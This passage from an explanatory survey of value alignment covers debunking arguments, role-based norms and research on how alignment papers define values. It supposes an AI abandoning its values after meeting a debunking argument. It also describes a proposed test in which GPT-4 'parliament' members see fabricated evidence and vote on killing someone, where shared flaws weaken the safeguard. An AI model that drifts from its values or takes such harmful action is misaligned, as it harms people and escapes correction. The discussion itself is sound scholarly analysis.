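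Some of these arguments target particular values, such as favouring our own species or wanting wrongdoers to suffer. An AI that served people's present wishes would act on those values. Other arguments target all moral values. These would also undermine the rival approach, because if no moral judgement is trustworthy, neither is the judgement that an AI should follow the true moral theory. Dale and Saad consider the arguments highly controversial, but think that even unsound ones matter because they can affect how confident people should be in a moral view and might change an AI's values.

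Dale and Saad themselves give the best reply on behalf of human wishes. People might want, on reflection, to take debunking arguments into account, and an AI that followed their wishes would then have to do so as well. For the extrapolation operator E, facts about evolution are part of the added information K. Ana's wish that wrongdoers suffer, for example, stays in u_Ana* if she would keep it after learning where it came from, and is left out otherwise.

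A critic who thinks that the informed Ana is still wrong needs a moral standard that does not depend on what informed people want. Constructivists deny that there is one. They hold that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. Etiquette works similarly. Our attitudes make its rules, so the fact that our manners could have developed differently does not show that we are mistaken about them. Dale and Saad answer that evolution may also have distorted our views about whether morality depends on attitudes.

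Debunking arguments can help to test targets but do not supply a replacement. The test is hard to formalise because philosophers disagree about which arguments succeed and how far they extend. An AI that first encountered such an argument after deployment might also abandon good values. Dale and Saad would prefer an AI to change its values too little rather than too much, because wrongly abandoning them could be catastrophic, whereas people could correct other mistakes later.

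One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which acts only when its members largely agree. In a proposed test, three versions of the language model GPT-4 represent utilitarianism, an ethics of duties and common-sense morality. Researchers show them fabricated evidence that evolution produced the belief that premature death is bad, independently of any moral facts. The three then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against prevents the killing. If each had an independent 10% chance of voting for it, all three would do so once in 1,000 votes. But versions of the same model may share a flaw, and if they always erred together, the rate would be one in ten.

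### Norms suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should follow norms suited to its social role, rather than match one person's preferences or add up many people's. Everyone affected should negotiate and agree on these norms. They give two reasons: preferences come from deeper values and norms, and some preferences are unacceptable. A good assistant, for example, would help a user with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best, and it might refuse to harm other people directly. If Ben wants Ana hurt, such an AI does not need to edit his utility function, because hurting her is not part of an assistant's job.

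Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most users might say they would enjoy this ability, so adding up their answers would favour allowing it. The paper suggests that copyright holders might instead have a veto. One justification is that respect for people requires taking their claims to their work seriously. Another is that everyone would prefer the veto after understanding its benefits and drawbacks. Similarly, developers who ask people which answers are harmful might give priority to the people the harm would affect most.

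Someone who defines Friendliness by human wishes can accept the second justification for the veto, because it appeals to informed preferences. An agreement among the people affected is one way of combining their preferences, applied to rules instead of outcomes. It raises the same problems as other bargains, including who takes part, what happens if they fail to agree, and whether people can gain by making threats. The appeal to respect is different, because it could support a veto even if most people would not want one on reflection.

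Norms that people agree on today might also look wrong to them later. Arbital raises this objection to an AI built to promote liberal democratic values, asking whether anyone would want to be stuck with an offhand definition of those values a million years from now. Renegotiating the norms would avoid this, as long as people could still change what the AI does.

People know roughly what an assistant is for, but an AI that could determine humanity's whole future has no comparable role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against relying on a single AI to serve everyone's combined preferences. They think that the calculation would be intractable, that developers' incentives conflict with impartial benevolence, and that the likely result is "a tyranny of creator values". These are good reasons to prefer many limited systems, but they give little guidance on what a single powerful AI should do if someone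 builds one.

Norms are easier to formalise than moral rightness, at least in part. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can derive some duties from others. An argumentation framework lists arguments and records which ones attack which. An argument is acceptable if accepted arguments counter every attack on it. Suppose the argument for printing a story faces the objection that the story copies an author's work. If the author gave permission, that fact counters the objection, and the argument for printing is acceptable. But if the author denies giving permission, the claim of permission and the denial attack each other, which leaves two defensible sets of arguments, one for printing and one against. The framework does not determine which set to adopt, and people still have to supply the arguments.

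### What alignment researchers mean by "values"

The dispute has had limited influence on technical work. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 91% did not specify which group's values an AI should follow.

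Some of these results are unsurprising because of how the papers were chosen. Smart and colleagues started with four influential papers on training AI with human feedback or to be helpful and harmless, then collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. Such papers are likely to rely on preferences. The readers also disagreed about some questions, giving the same answer 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, but only 75.1% on whether it defined values. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.47 and 0.22, where 1 is perfect. The survey is good evidence that researchers rarely defend their use of preferences, but it does not show that preferences are the wrong standard.

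In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that it is more useful to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs than to search for the correct values. Even an AI with the right objective can fail people if nobody can check its outputs. One of his examples is predictive policing, in which software trained on biased arrest records affects communities that have little power to correct it. He concludes that alignment is a continuing task for institutions, which must set objectives, evaluate systems and let the people affected challenge the results.

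This is persuasive for systems that institutions can revise, and these may not need an exact formula. But an institution that decides what counts as "enough" still has to weigh one group's losses against another's gains, as the formula does. If people could not correct a superhuman AI after switching it on, they would also have to settle those challenges first.
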